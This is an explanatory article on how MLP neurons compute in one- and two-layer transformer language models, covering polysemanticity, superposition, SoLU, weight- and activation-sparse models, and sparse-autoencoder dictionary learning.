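# Features and computation in the MLP layers of one- and two-layer language models

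## What does the MLP layer do in a language model with one or two layers?

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Nearly all language models today are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each token position separately.

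MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), so any explanation of how such a model makes its predictions has to include them. Elhage and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, started with models of one or two layers, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96. Even in these small models, they left out the MLPs for most of the work, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". Two years later, another Anthropic team studied a one-layer transformer with an ordinary MLP. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described this model as, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

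### One layer, step by step

A transformer keeps one vector x, the residual stream, for each token position, and every part of the model adds its output to x. In the small models discussed here, x has 128 or 512 coordinates.

The model first embeds the token. It takes the token's column from a matrix W_E, which has one column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and uses that column as the starting value of x.

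Next comes attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. At position i, a head computes a score for each position up to and including i, turns the scores into weights A_ij that sum to one (with the softmax function), and adds this to x_i:

Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from position j and how it changes the vector at position i. In the text "keep that in", the vector at "in" can then encode that "keep" appeared two tokens earlier.

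Then the MLP acts on each position separately:

a = φ(W_in·LN(x) + b_in)

MLP output = W_out·a + b_out

LN stands for LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so that the MLP always receives a vector of the same overall size. The matrix W_in maps this vector to one with more coordinates, usually four times as many. The nonlinear activation function φ is then applied to each coordinate to give a, whose coordinates are the neurons. W_out maps the neurons back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to x.

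The last step is the unembedding. The model applies LayerNorm once more and multiplies the result by a matrix W_U, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Three activation functions matter for these models. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. GELU is a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's softmax value, computed across the layer. Anthropic designed SoLU to make neurons easier to interpret.

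A neuron is defined by a row of W_in, a bias, and a column of W_out. The row determines how much each direction of the residual stream raises or lowers the neuron's input, the bias sets its threshold, and the column is the vector it adds to the residual stream when active.

### On the way out, neurons simply add

In a one-layer model nothing stands between the MLP and the logits except the final LayerNorm and the unembedding. Write w_i for the column of W_out that belongs to neuron i, and s for the standard deviation by which the final LayerNorm divides. Leaving aside the subtraction of the mean, which is itself linear, neuron i adds

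a_i · W_U w_i / s

to the logits. The vector W_U w_i holds the neuron's logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the weight for " Paris" is 0.4 after division by s, then an activation of 3 adds 1.2 to that token's score and an activation of 6 adds 2.4, whatever the other neurons are doing.

However, s depends on the whole residual vector, so one very large activation raises s and shrinks every other contribution a little. The usual remedy is to record s on one run of the model and treat it as a constant while varying everything else. Nanda calls this "fixing LayerNorm" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Bricken and colleagues use a similar approximation. They also shift each set of logit weights so that its median is zero, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

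Components' contributions add linearly in the logits but not in the probabilities. Suppose a hundred components each add 1 to the logit of the correct token, and the next most likely token has a logit of zero. Removing any one component barely changes the correct token's probability, although together they produced the prediction. Nanda uses this case to argue for measuring contributions in logits. Looking only at logit weights, however, can make a neuron seem more important than it is. A neuron may have a large logit weight for a token but little effect on that token's probability, because its activations are tiny or because it fires only where other contributions have already made the token very unlikely. Reading the weights is a good start, but measuring a component's effect still requires switching it off and looking at the predictions.

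In a two-layer model, this simple arithmetic holds only for the second MLP. The first MLP's output also goes into the second attention layer, where it can change which tokens the heads attend to, and into the second MLP, where it passes through another nonlinearity. For example, a second-layer neuron might compute ReLU(y − 2), where y is 1.5 times the activation of a first-layer neuron. It outputs 0 when that activation is 1, and 1 when it is 2. The first-layer neuron still has a direct, linear effect on the logits, but a table of logit weights shows only that effect and leaves out the ones that pass through the second layer.

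### What attention cannot do alone

Elhage and colleagues made progress on attention-only models because these models can be described without their hidden vectors, using tables in which every number refers to tokens that a person can look up. Everything in a one-layer attention-only model apart from the softmax (and LayerNorm, which they set aside) is matrix multiplication, so the model can be expanded into a sum of paths. One path goes directly from embedding to unembedding and gives the table W_U W_E, which contains a score for every possible next token given only the current one. Each attention head adds another path, with the table W_U W_O W_V W_E, which gives the effect of the attended token on the score of every possible next token. A third kind of table, also indexed by tokens, gives the attention scores.

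With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting understanding to knowing how to query a large database. Still, the description no longer includes the residual stream.

The same rewriting exposes an error these models make. "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay" are both common phrases. A single head that attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises both "mind" and "bay", must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Its attention weight depends on the pair (keep, in) and its effect on the output depends on the pair (keep, mind), but no number in the head depends on all three tokens. The direct path from embedding to unembedding can add a preference for "mind" after "in", but it adds the same preference after every "in", even without an earlier "keep". A second head could separate the phrases, but these models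 have few heads to spare. One of the models Elhage and colleagues examined had twelve, and ten of those mostly copied earlier tokens.

More generally, attention alone is poorly suited to detecting that two tokens have both appeared. Once the attention weights are fixed, the score of a next token is a sum with one term for each token in the text. Suppose a continuation is likely only when A and B have both appeared. Neither token should raise the score on its own, but if each adds zero, the two together also add zero. The attention weights depend nonlinearly on the text, so the model can partly work around this, but it is awkward because softmax fixes the total attention, and more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

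### One neuron that detects a conjunction

An MLP neuron can do this easily. Let x1 be 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be the same for B. A neuron with an input weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1 computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The last column shows the same neuron's output with GELU.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
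| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

The output for A and B together, minus the outputs for A alone and B alone, plus the output for neither, is 1 for the ReLU neuron and 0.68 for the GELU neuron. It is zero for any function that only adds a term for A to a term for B.

Now let A be "the word 'keep' appeared recently", which an attention head can bring to the current position, and let B be "the current token is 'in'", which the embedding supplies. If the neuron's output vector raises the logit of "mind", the model predicts "mind" after "keep … in" without making it more likely after "keep … at". A second neuron can raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … at" in the same way.

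The detector depends on its bias. With a bias of 0, the neuron would add its two inputs, because neither is ever negative and so the nonlinearity would have no effect. The detector also depends on its inputs staying near 0 and 1. If x1 reaches 2 while B is absent, the neuron outputs 1, the same as when both features are present.

The nonlinearity that makes this possible also prevents the rewriting that worked for attention. If φ were the identity function, the MLP would contribute one more table, W_U W_out W_in W_E, and we could leave its neurons out of the description, as we did with the residual stream. With ReLU, the layer acts as a fixed matrix only while the same neurons are active. Inputs that activate different sets of neurons give different matrices, and 512 neurons allow far too many sets to list. Bricken and colleagues conclude that understanding even this model requires a way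 to break the neuron activations into meaningful parts.

### Features, directions and overlap

Such a part is usually called a feature. Nanda defines a feature as a property of the input, or of some piece of the input, and adds that in practice people use the word for properties that the model actually represents. Examples are "this text is Python code" and "this token is the name of a variable that holds a list". Nanda acknowledges that the definition is loose.

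Most work on these models assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular vector in activation space. A layer adds the feature by adding some multiple of that vector, and a later layer reads it by projecting onto a direction, which takes one dot product. The assumption is natural for a network that consists mostly of matrix multiplications, since a dot product is the only kind of reading that every layer can do with little computation.

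The coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model with identical behavior. This doesn't work inside the MLP, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the activation vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes on which ReLU acts, one per neuron, therefore do have a special status, and they are called the neuron basis.

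Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Nanda judges the idea that each neuron represents one feature to be mostly true of Inception v1, an image classifier that earlier researchers studied in detail, and at best slightly true of transformers.

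A leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn 120 degrees apart on a sheet of paper, can represent three features in two dimensions. But the features interfere with each other. When only the first is active, projecting onto the three arrows gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, although the second and third features are absent. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and recovers 1, 0, 0. When the first two features are active together, however, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are active, the arrows cancel out.

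So the scheme is worthwhile when features are rare, because the model copes well when one feature is present and badly when two are present together. If two independent features each occur on 1% of tokens, exactly one of them is present on about 2% of tokens and both on only 0.01%.

Interference causes more trouble when a neuron computes with the readings. In the earlier example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), suppose an unrelated feature overlaps with the direction for A, so that x1 is 0.3 when A is absent. If B is present, the neuron outputs 0.3 when it should output 0. Lowering the bias to −1.3 removes this error, but it also reduces the output from 1 to 0.7 when A and B are both present. This trade-off does not arise in the same form when a layer only stores many features in few dimensions, so storing features in superposition and computing new ones in superposition are separate problems.

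Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models whose neurons typically fired one at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A simple example shows why. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model is certain of the next token a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favors the polysemantic neuron.

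### The models people study

Most of the evidence comes from two small families of models. One, from Anthropic, is a pair of one-layer transformers with ReLU neurons, a residual stream of width 128 and 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained both on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and changed only the random seed, so anything that appears in both is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. They chose a single layer partly because its neurons have a direct path to the logits. However, they acknowledge that a model whose neurons act linearly on the output is more likely than a deep one to represent its features as directions, so success here may not carry over to deeper models.

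Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the attention-only study, trained the other family, which is public. It consists of twelve toy language models, with one to four layers and three variants at each depth: attention only, GELU neurons and SoLU neurons. All have a residual stream of width 512 and were trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% from web text and 20% from Python code. Models of equal depth started from the same weights and received the data in the same order, which makes comparisons between activation functions cleaner. The models have short names such as GELU-1L and GELU-2L.

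Published analyses give GELU-1L either 2,048 or 1,024 neurons, and the larger number is right. Most people load these models through the TransformerLens software library. According to its documentation, *Hooked Transformer Config*, the MLP is by default four times as wide as the residual stream, which gives 2,048 neurons for GELU-1L's residual stream width of 512. This default isn't specific to GELU-1L, but file sizes support it. The weights take up 213 MB for the one-layer model in Nanda's *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code* and 254 MB for the four-layer model in Nanda's *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*, so three extra layers add 41 MB. At four bytes per number, the attention and MLP weights of three layers would need about 38 MB with 2,048 neurons per layer, but only about 25 MB with 1,024. With 2,048 neurons, the attention masks in the files probably account for the remaining 3 MB.

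For anyone repeating the older experiments, TransformerLens' *Model Tables* now list HookedTransformer, the original way to load models, as deprecated, though it still works throughout version 3.

### Where things stood at the turn of 2023

In a list of open problems on toy language models published around the turn of 2023, Nanda wrote that nobody had yet published an example of a fully understood transformer neuron. By then, researchers had traced several attention circuits in detail.

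A one-layer model looks like the easiest place to find that missing example, because a neuron's inputs come from token embeddings and one round of attention, and its output goes straight to the logits. In the list, Nanda therefore asks how far anyone can get with one neuron in such a model. One proposed exercise is to pick a neuron that seems to represent some feature, use the embedding and attention weights to work out which direction in the residual stream ought to activate it, and compare that direction with the neuron's actual input weights. Another is to look for neurons whose behavior a few lines of code can reproduce, then run that code over a lot of text to see where it fails. Nanda also asks whether adding an MLP fixes the "keep in bay" error in a trained model, and if so how. The arithmetic above shows that a neuron could fix it, but training might have found some other use for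 the neurons.

The exercises include a warning about which neuron to study. If the next token can be predicted from the current token, either alone or together with one earlier token, the embedding and attention heads may already make that prediction, and studying the neuron will reveal little about what the MLP is for.

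## How much can be learned by reading single neurons?

Reading a neuron means finding out when it fires and what effect it has when it does. In a one-layer model, a researcher can do both. To find out when the neuron fires, they run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and look for what the passages with the strongest activations have in common. To find its effect, they compute its logit weights and list the tokens whose logits it raises and lowers most. The first method depends on the text and human judgment and the second on the weights alone, so researchers can use each to check the other. For example, if the passages all seem to be French, they can test that guess by checking whether the neuron raises the logits of French word endings.

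### Three neurons in a one-layer model

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) read several neurons this way. One fires on base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so "hello world" becomes "aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=". Its logit weights increase the logits of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and decrease those of ordinary English fragments. The neuron therefore implements a rule that a person can state: in base64 text, the next token is more likely to be base64 too.

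Another neuron fires on text in capital letters, and a third on a number followed by a comma, such as the "12," in "12,500". The comma alone is a poor predictor of what comes next, since most commas precede a space and a word. To detect a number followed by a comma, the neuron has to combine the current token with an earlier one, a kind of conjunction that attention handles badly and an MLP neuron handles easily.

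Elhage and colleagues were too optimistic when they concluded that they could now reverse-engineer a complete one-layer transformer, which they had previously managed only without MLPs. They had a few clear examples from a model they had altered to make its neurons easier to interpret. Fifteen months later, Bricken's team at the same company still described the ordinary one-layer transformer as a model they didn't understand.

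### An activation function that favors single neurons

The alteration was a new activation function. In ordinary models, Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer, despite a lot of effort. GELU(x) is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), so each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax across the layer:

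SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)_i = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

Each neuron keeps a share of its input, and the shares add up to one. In a layer of four neurons, this gives:

| Inputs | SoLU outputs |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the two large inputs reduce the small ones to almost nothing. The other two rows show a feature on one neuron and a feature spread over four. A fairer comparison uses (2, 2, 2, 2), which has length 4, the same as (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. The feature on a single neuron loses 5% of its size and the spread-out one loses 75%, which favors giving an important feature its own neuron during training.

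Competition between neurons gets stronger as the layer gets wider. In a layer of 2,048 neurons where all the other inputs are zero, a neuron needs an input of about 7.6 to output half of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, compares this competition to lateral inhibition in the nervous system, where an active cell suppresses its neighbors.

### What LayerNorm lets back in

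On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to read but made models perform much worse. SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. At every size from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), models with this change performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

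Unfortunately, the repair partly undoes what SoLU was for. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the activations, so multiplying all of them by the same number changes nothing. The denominator of the softmax is such a number, and it cancels:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

In a layer of eight neurons, feature P might give one neuron an input of 4, and feature Q might give four other neurons an input of 1 each. When P occurs alone, SoLU outputs 3.5 on its neuron. When Q occurs alone, SoLU outputs only 0.18 on each of its four neurons, and anyone reading the activations would probably ignore them. But LayerNorm rescales both output vectors to the same length, which raises each of Q's neurons to 1, so Q still has its full effect on the rest of the model. When P and Q occur together, the output on P's neuron is 80 times that on each of Q's, and Q almost disappears.

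Elhage and colleagues suspected that in trained models, too, features on single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and spread-out features take effect when none is. To check, they compared the texts that activate a neuron before and after the extra LayerNorm, at all levels of activation. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. A team member sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the difference was large.

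This makes any SoLU neuron harder to interpret. Researchers inspect its activations before the extra LayerNorm, but W_out multiplies the values after it, so a neuron that looks almost inactive may contribute a good deal to the logits. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had seen all the features. They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since models improved once they could use it again.

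SoLU and GELU models can represent text differently even when they perform equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. Joining a SoLU model to a GELU model, in either order, gave a higher loss than joining two GELU models. The loss was highest when the SoLU layers came first. Ordinary tests on downstream tasks did not easily reveal the difference.

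### The blinded test

To find out how much SoLU helps, Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model. An evaluator from the team, who did not know which model a neuron came from, saw about 20 passages on which the neuron fired strongly and had one or two minutes to decide whether it was interpretable. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

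From 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. With 60 neurons per model, a gap of 25 points is nearly three standard errors, and it appeared at four sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a gap of only one standard error. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU does not explain the whole difference.

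One evaluator was also stricter about ordinary neurons, passing only about 20% of them while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% of SoLU neurons. In later conversations, the stricter evaluator seemed less willing to ignore weak activations.

The main problem with the test turned out to be weak activations. Top examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that this would predict whether it has one meaning in general. They later added a note to the paper saying that further experiments had made them more pessimistic, particularly about models designed to have clean strong activations, as SoLU models are. The 60% is therefore better read as the share of neurons with a clear main use than as the share with only one use. Bricken and colleagues responded by judging neurons and dictionary-learning features on examples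 from the whole range of activation.

The passages also rarely included text that fit the rule but didn't activate the neuron, so an evaluator could write "music" for a neuron that fires only on opera. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, avoided this problem by starting from the feature. They labeled tokens for more than 100 features, such as "this is Python code", and searched for the single neuron that best predicted each label in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This method gives both false positive and false negative rates. If a neuron fires on nearly all Python code but also on much else, it either mixes features or represents something broader. If it fires only on Python code but misses most of it, it probably represents something narrower.

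Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that each seemed to represent one feature, usually a broad one such as the language of a text. Many neurons in early layers fired on many unrelated word sequences, and the model appeared to represent a phrase like "social security" with several such neurons in combination. Even for the neurons that seemed most specific to one feature, they did not think their methods could establish that a neuron represented nothing else.

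### Why sparse activations do not guarantee clean neurons

SoLU only discourages weak activations, but Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models they trained to fire one neuron at a time. They give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D. The cross-entropy loss is lower if the neuron fires on both A and B (ln 2 ≈ 0.69) than if it fires on A alone (¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82).

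This loss equals ln 4 minus the entropy of the neuron's state, because the feature determines the state. An on-off neuron has the highest entropy when it is on half the time. The cross-entropy loss is therefore lowest when the neuron divides the data evenly, whether or not the features on each side have anything in common.

A different loss can change the result. Suppose the model has to output a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, and its loss is the squared distance from that vector. For m equally common features that share a state, the best output is their average, and the error is 1 − 1/m. Firing on A alone then costs ¾ · ⅔ = ½, and firing on A and B also costs ½, so training has no reason to prefer either. If A is somewhat more common than the others, squared error favors the clean neuron while cross-entropy still favors the mixed one:

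| Frequencies of A, B, C, D | Loss function | Fires on A | Fires on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | Cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | Squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 34%, 22%, 22%, 22% | Cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 34%, 22%, 22%, 22% | Squared error | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make the neurons of language models trained on cross-entropy fully monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one feature. Precisely monosemantic neurons do exist in networks that don't model language. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), researchers trained small networks on artificial features and divided each neuron's activation on its strongest feature by the sum of its activations on all features. In a network of 1,024 neurons, a distinct group scored almost exactly 1, the score of a neuron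 that responds to only one feature.

However, the cross-entropy argument explains why neurons mix features only in cases where there are too few firing patterns to separate them. One on-off neuron has two states for four features. Three neurons, of which at most one fires, have four states, enough to separate all the features and bring the loss to zero. The argument doesn't show how cleanly the neurons in a very wide layer could separate features.

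### Sparse models in 2025 and 2026

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built such a layer. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and keeps only the eight largest activations at each token. To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe it from its strongest examples and then use the description to separate ten new passages that activate the neuron from ten that don't. Average accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An ordinary model of the same width scored 0.67, and an ordinary model that predicted text equally well scored 0.61. The researchers also inspected 20 neurons by hand and found a clear meaning for each, such as verbs of planning or the moral at the end of a story.

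So the pessimism of 2023 was too sweeping about what sparse training can achieve. But to get readable neurons, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss. Children's stories also contain far fewer features than web text. And the test sampled active passages in proportion to activation strength, so, like the 2022 test, it gave little weight to weak activations.

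Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to look directly at how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical neuron in the imitation drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the imitation combined four unrelated functions: predicting body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words like "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". A reader who saw only that neuron's top passages would probably have noticed one or two of these.

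Another approach is to make the weights sparse, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. In one of them, a neuron in the first MLP layer fires on any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses both to close the string correctly. The parts of the model needed for such simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with equal loss. Some neurons still mixed features, especially in harder tasks. The models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

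Gao and colleagues found these small circuits by deleting everything that a task did not require. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiments and found units whose meaning changed after the deletions. For example, one MLP output distinguished questions from statements in the reduced model but not in the full one. An interpretation of a neuron in the reduced model is therefore reliable only if it also holds in the full model.

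An interpretation can also fail on new text, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) showed for single MLP weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule by switching the weight off wherever the rule didn't apply. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 37% of the sampled weights passed on the text used to write the rules, but only 15% passed reliably on new text. In an ordinary pretrained model, the share fell from 12% to 0.4%, so nearly all the apparent explanations there were accidents of the sample.

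### Splitting a neuron's weights by vocabulary

Most models have ordinary weights and activations, and researchers are still interested in their neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rebuild activations from a few features at a time. If a neuron mixes several meanings, the natural next step is to separate them.

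Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. They start from the same list as the one-layer method, the score that a neuron's weights give to every token in the vocabulary, and measure its kurtosis:

kurtosis = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. A neuron that raised the scores of 50 tokens equally out of 50,000 and left the rest unchanged would have a kurtosis of about 1,000, whereas combining many such sets of tokens gives a distribution more like a bell curve. In two models with seven billion parameters, neurons already known to represent a single concept typically ranked in the top 5–10% for kurtosis.

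The method, called ROTATE, searches for a vector that points in nearly the same direction as the neuron's weights but has higher kurtosis. It then hides the tokens that stand out in that vector's scores and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

One example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. Each neuron in this model has two input vectors and multiplies their readings together, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Neuron 9005 is positive on technical text about plus and minus signs or comparisons, and negative on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". A positive activation promotes related words such as "negative" and "positive", and a negative one promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". A ReLU neuron could not promote two different sets of words in this way,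 because its output is never negative.

To test the channels, the team had a language model write texts that fit a channel's description and texts that didn't. The neuron fired significantly more on the matching texts for 46–71% of channels, depending on the model and layer. The figure was 33–49% for SAE features matched to the same neurons and 17–25% for random descriptions. In another test, a language model picked the right description out of five for 49–60% of the texts that strongly activate a neuron, compared with 20% for guessing. The channels did better than these baselines, but in the weaker layers more than half of the descriptions failed the first test.

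Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on others. The team had assigned each text to the channel that best matched its activation vector, which made some difference inevitable, but the difference was much larger than this method alone would require.

Most of a channel's top tokens do not appear near the top of the neuron's own list. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97% of these tokens ranked outside the top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that the channels recover meanings that are hard to see in the neuron's own list. However, tokens unrelated to the neuron would also have a median rank near the middle, so the token lists alone cannot show that a channel belongs to its neuron, and the tests on the neuron's behavior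 are needed to establish this.

ROTATE can find only meanings that align with the vocabulary, and the experiments covered two models with billions of parameters. The output side of the method should work well on a one-layer model, because each neuron acts directly on the logits. The input side is harder, because a neuron's input weights act on a mixture of the current token's embedding and information that attention has moved from earlier tokens.

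## What features does dictionary learning find in a one-layer model?

Dictionary learning leaves the model as it is and looks for readable directions in the space of its neurons. Bricken and colleagues applied it to the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer. They assumed that each activation vector a is roughly a sum of a few feature directions:

a ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here d_i is a fixed vector of length 1 over the 512 neurons, f_i is the activation of feature i on the current token (zero or positive), and b is a constant vector. The vectors d_i form the dictionary. It usually contains more vectors than there are neurons, but on any one token nearly all the f_i should be zero.

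### The sparse autoencoder

To find the dictionary, the team trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that receives a and tries to output a copy, â:

f = ReLU(W_e (a − b_d) + b_e)

â = W_d f + b_d

Row i of W_e is the encoder vector of feature i, which detects the feature. Column i of W_d is its decoder vector d_i, which the feature adds to the copy when it is active. Training minimizes the average of

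‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term measures the error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with every unit of activation and so pushes most activations to zero. Training also keeps every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise, it could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors.

The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a − b_d is c times one decoder vector and no other feature is active. The loss is then (c − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = c − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the activation by λ/2, and misses the feature when c is below λ/2.

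Bricken and colleagues collected training data by running the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile and recording the MLP activations at 250 tokens in each. They then shuffled the activation vectors. Training ran for one million steps with 8,192 vectors each, which used just over 8 billion vectors with no repeats. They judged subjectively that more data made the features "sharper" and easier to interpret. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the published analysis concerns one with 4,096.

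Some features stop firing during training. At four points in the first 100,000 steps, the team redirected features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps toward activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features never fired on a test set of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The general statistics below exclude both groups.

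### Why 512 numbers can determine 4,096

Normally 512 equations cannot determine 4,096 unknowns, but looking for a sparse solution can narrow the possibilities to one. The three arrows drawn 120 degrees apart show how. The second and third arrows add up to the reverse of the first, so a vector of length 2 along the first arrow can be written as 2 times the first arrow, or as 3 times the first plus 1 times each of the others. The amounts (2 + t, t, t) work for any t ≥ 0. Their total is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so an L1 penalty selects the only solution that uses a single arrow.

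The same reasoning works in 512 dimensions. Suppose two different combinations, each of at most k features, gave the same activation vector. Their difference would be a combination of at most 2k feature directions that equals zero. If the directions are in general position, any 512 of them are linearly independent, so this can't happen when k is 256 or less. So when at most 256 features are active, no other combination of at most 256 features gives the same vector. In practice, noise and closely similar directions lower this limit a great deal.

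A unique answer may still be hard to find. There are about 10^54 ways to choose 20 active features out of 4,096, and the exact problem, known as compressed sensing, is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The SAE's encoder uses only one dot product and one threshold per feature. Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness as an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the transformer itself cannot read, whereas an SAE is built much like an MLP layer and should be limited to similar computations.

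### A feature for Arabic script

One of the 4,096 features fires on text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. To test this description on millions of tokens without having people read them, the team used the score log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)), which measures how much more likely a string s is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. This score is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character.

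Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises to 98% at activations above 5 and falls to 25% when the feature is barely active. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the overall share, so a weak activation is still evidence of Arabic, although most of the tokens that cause one are not Arabic. Activations on other text have a limited effect in a one-layer model, because a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, and most of this feature's total activation comes from Arabic text.

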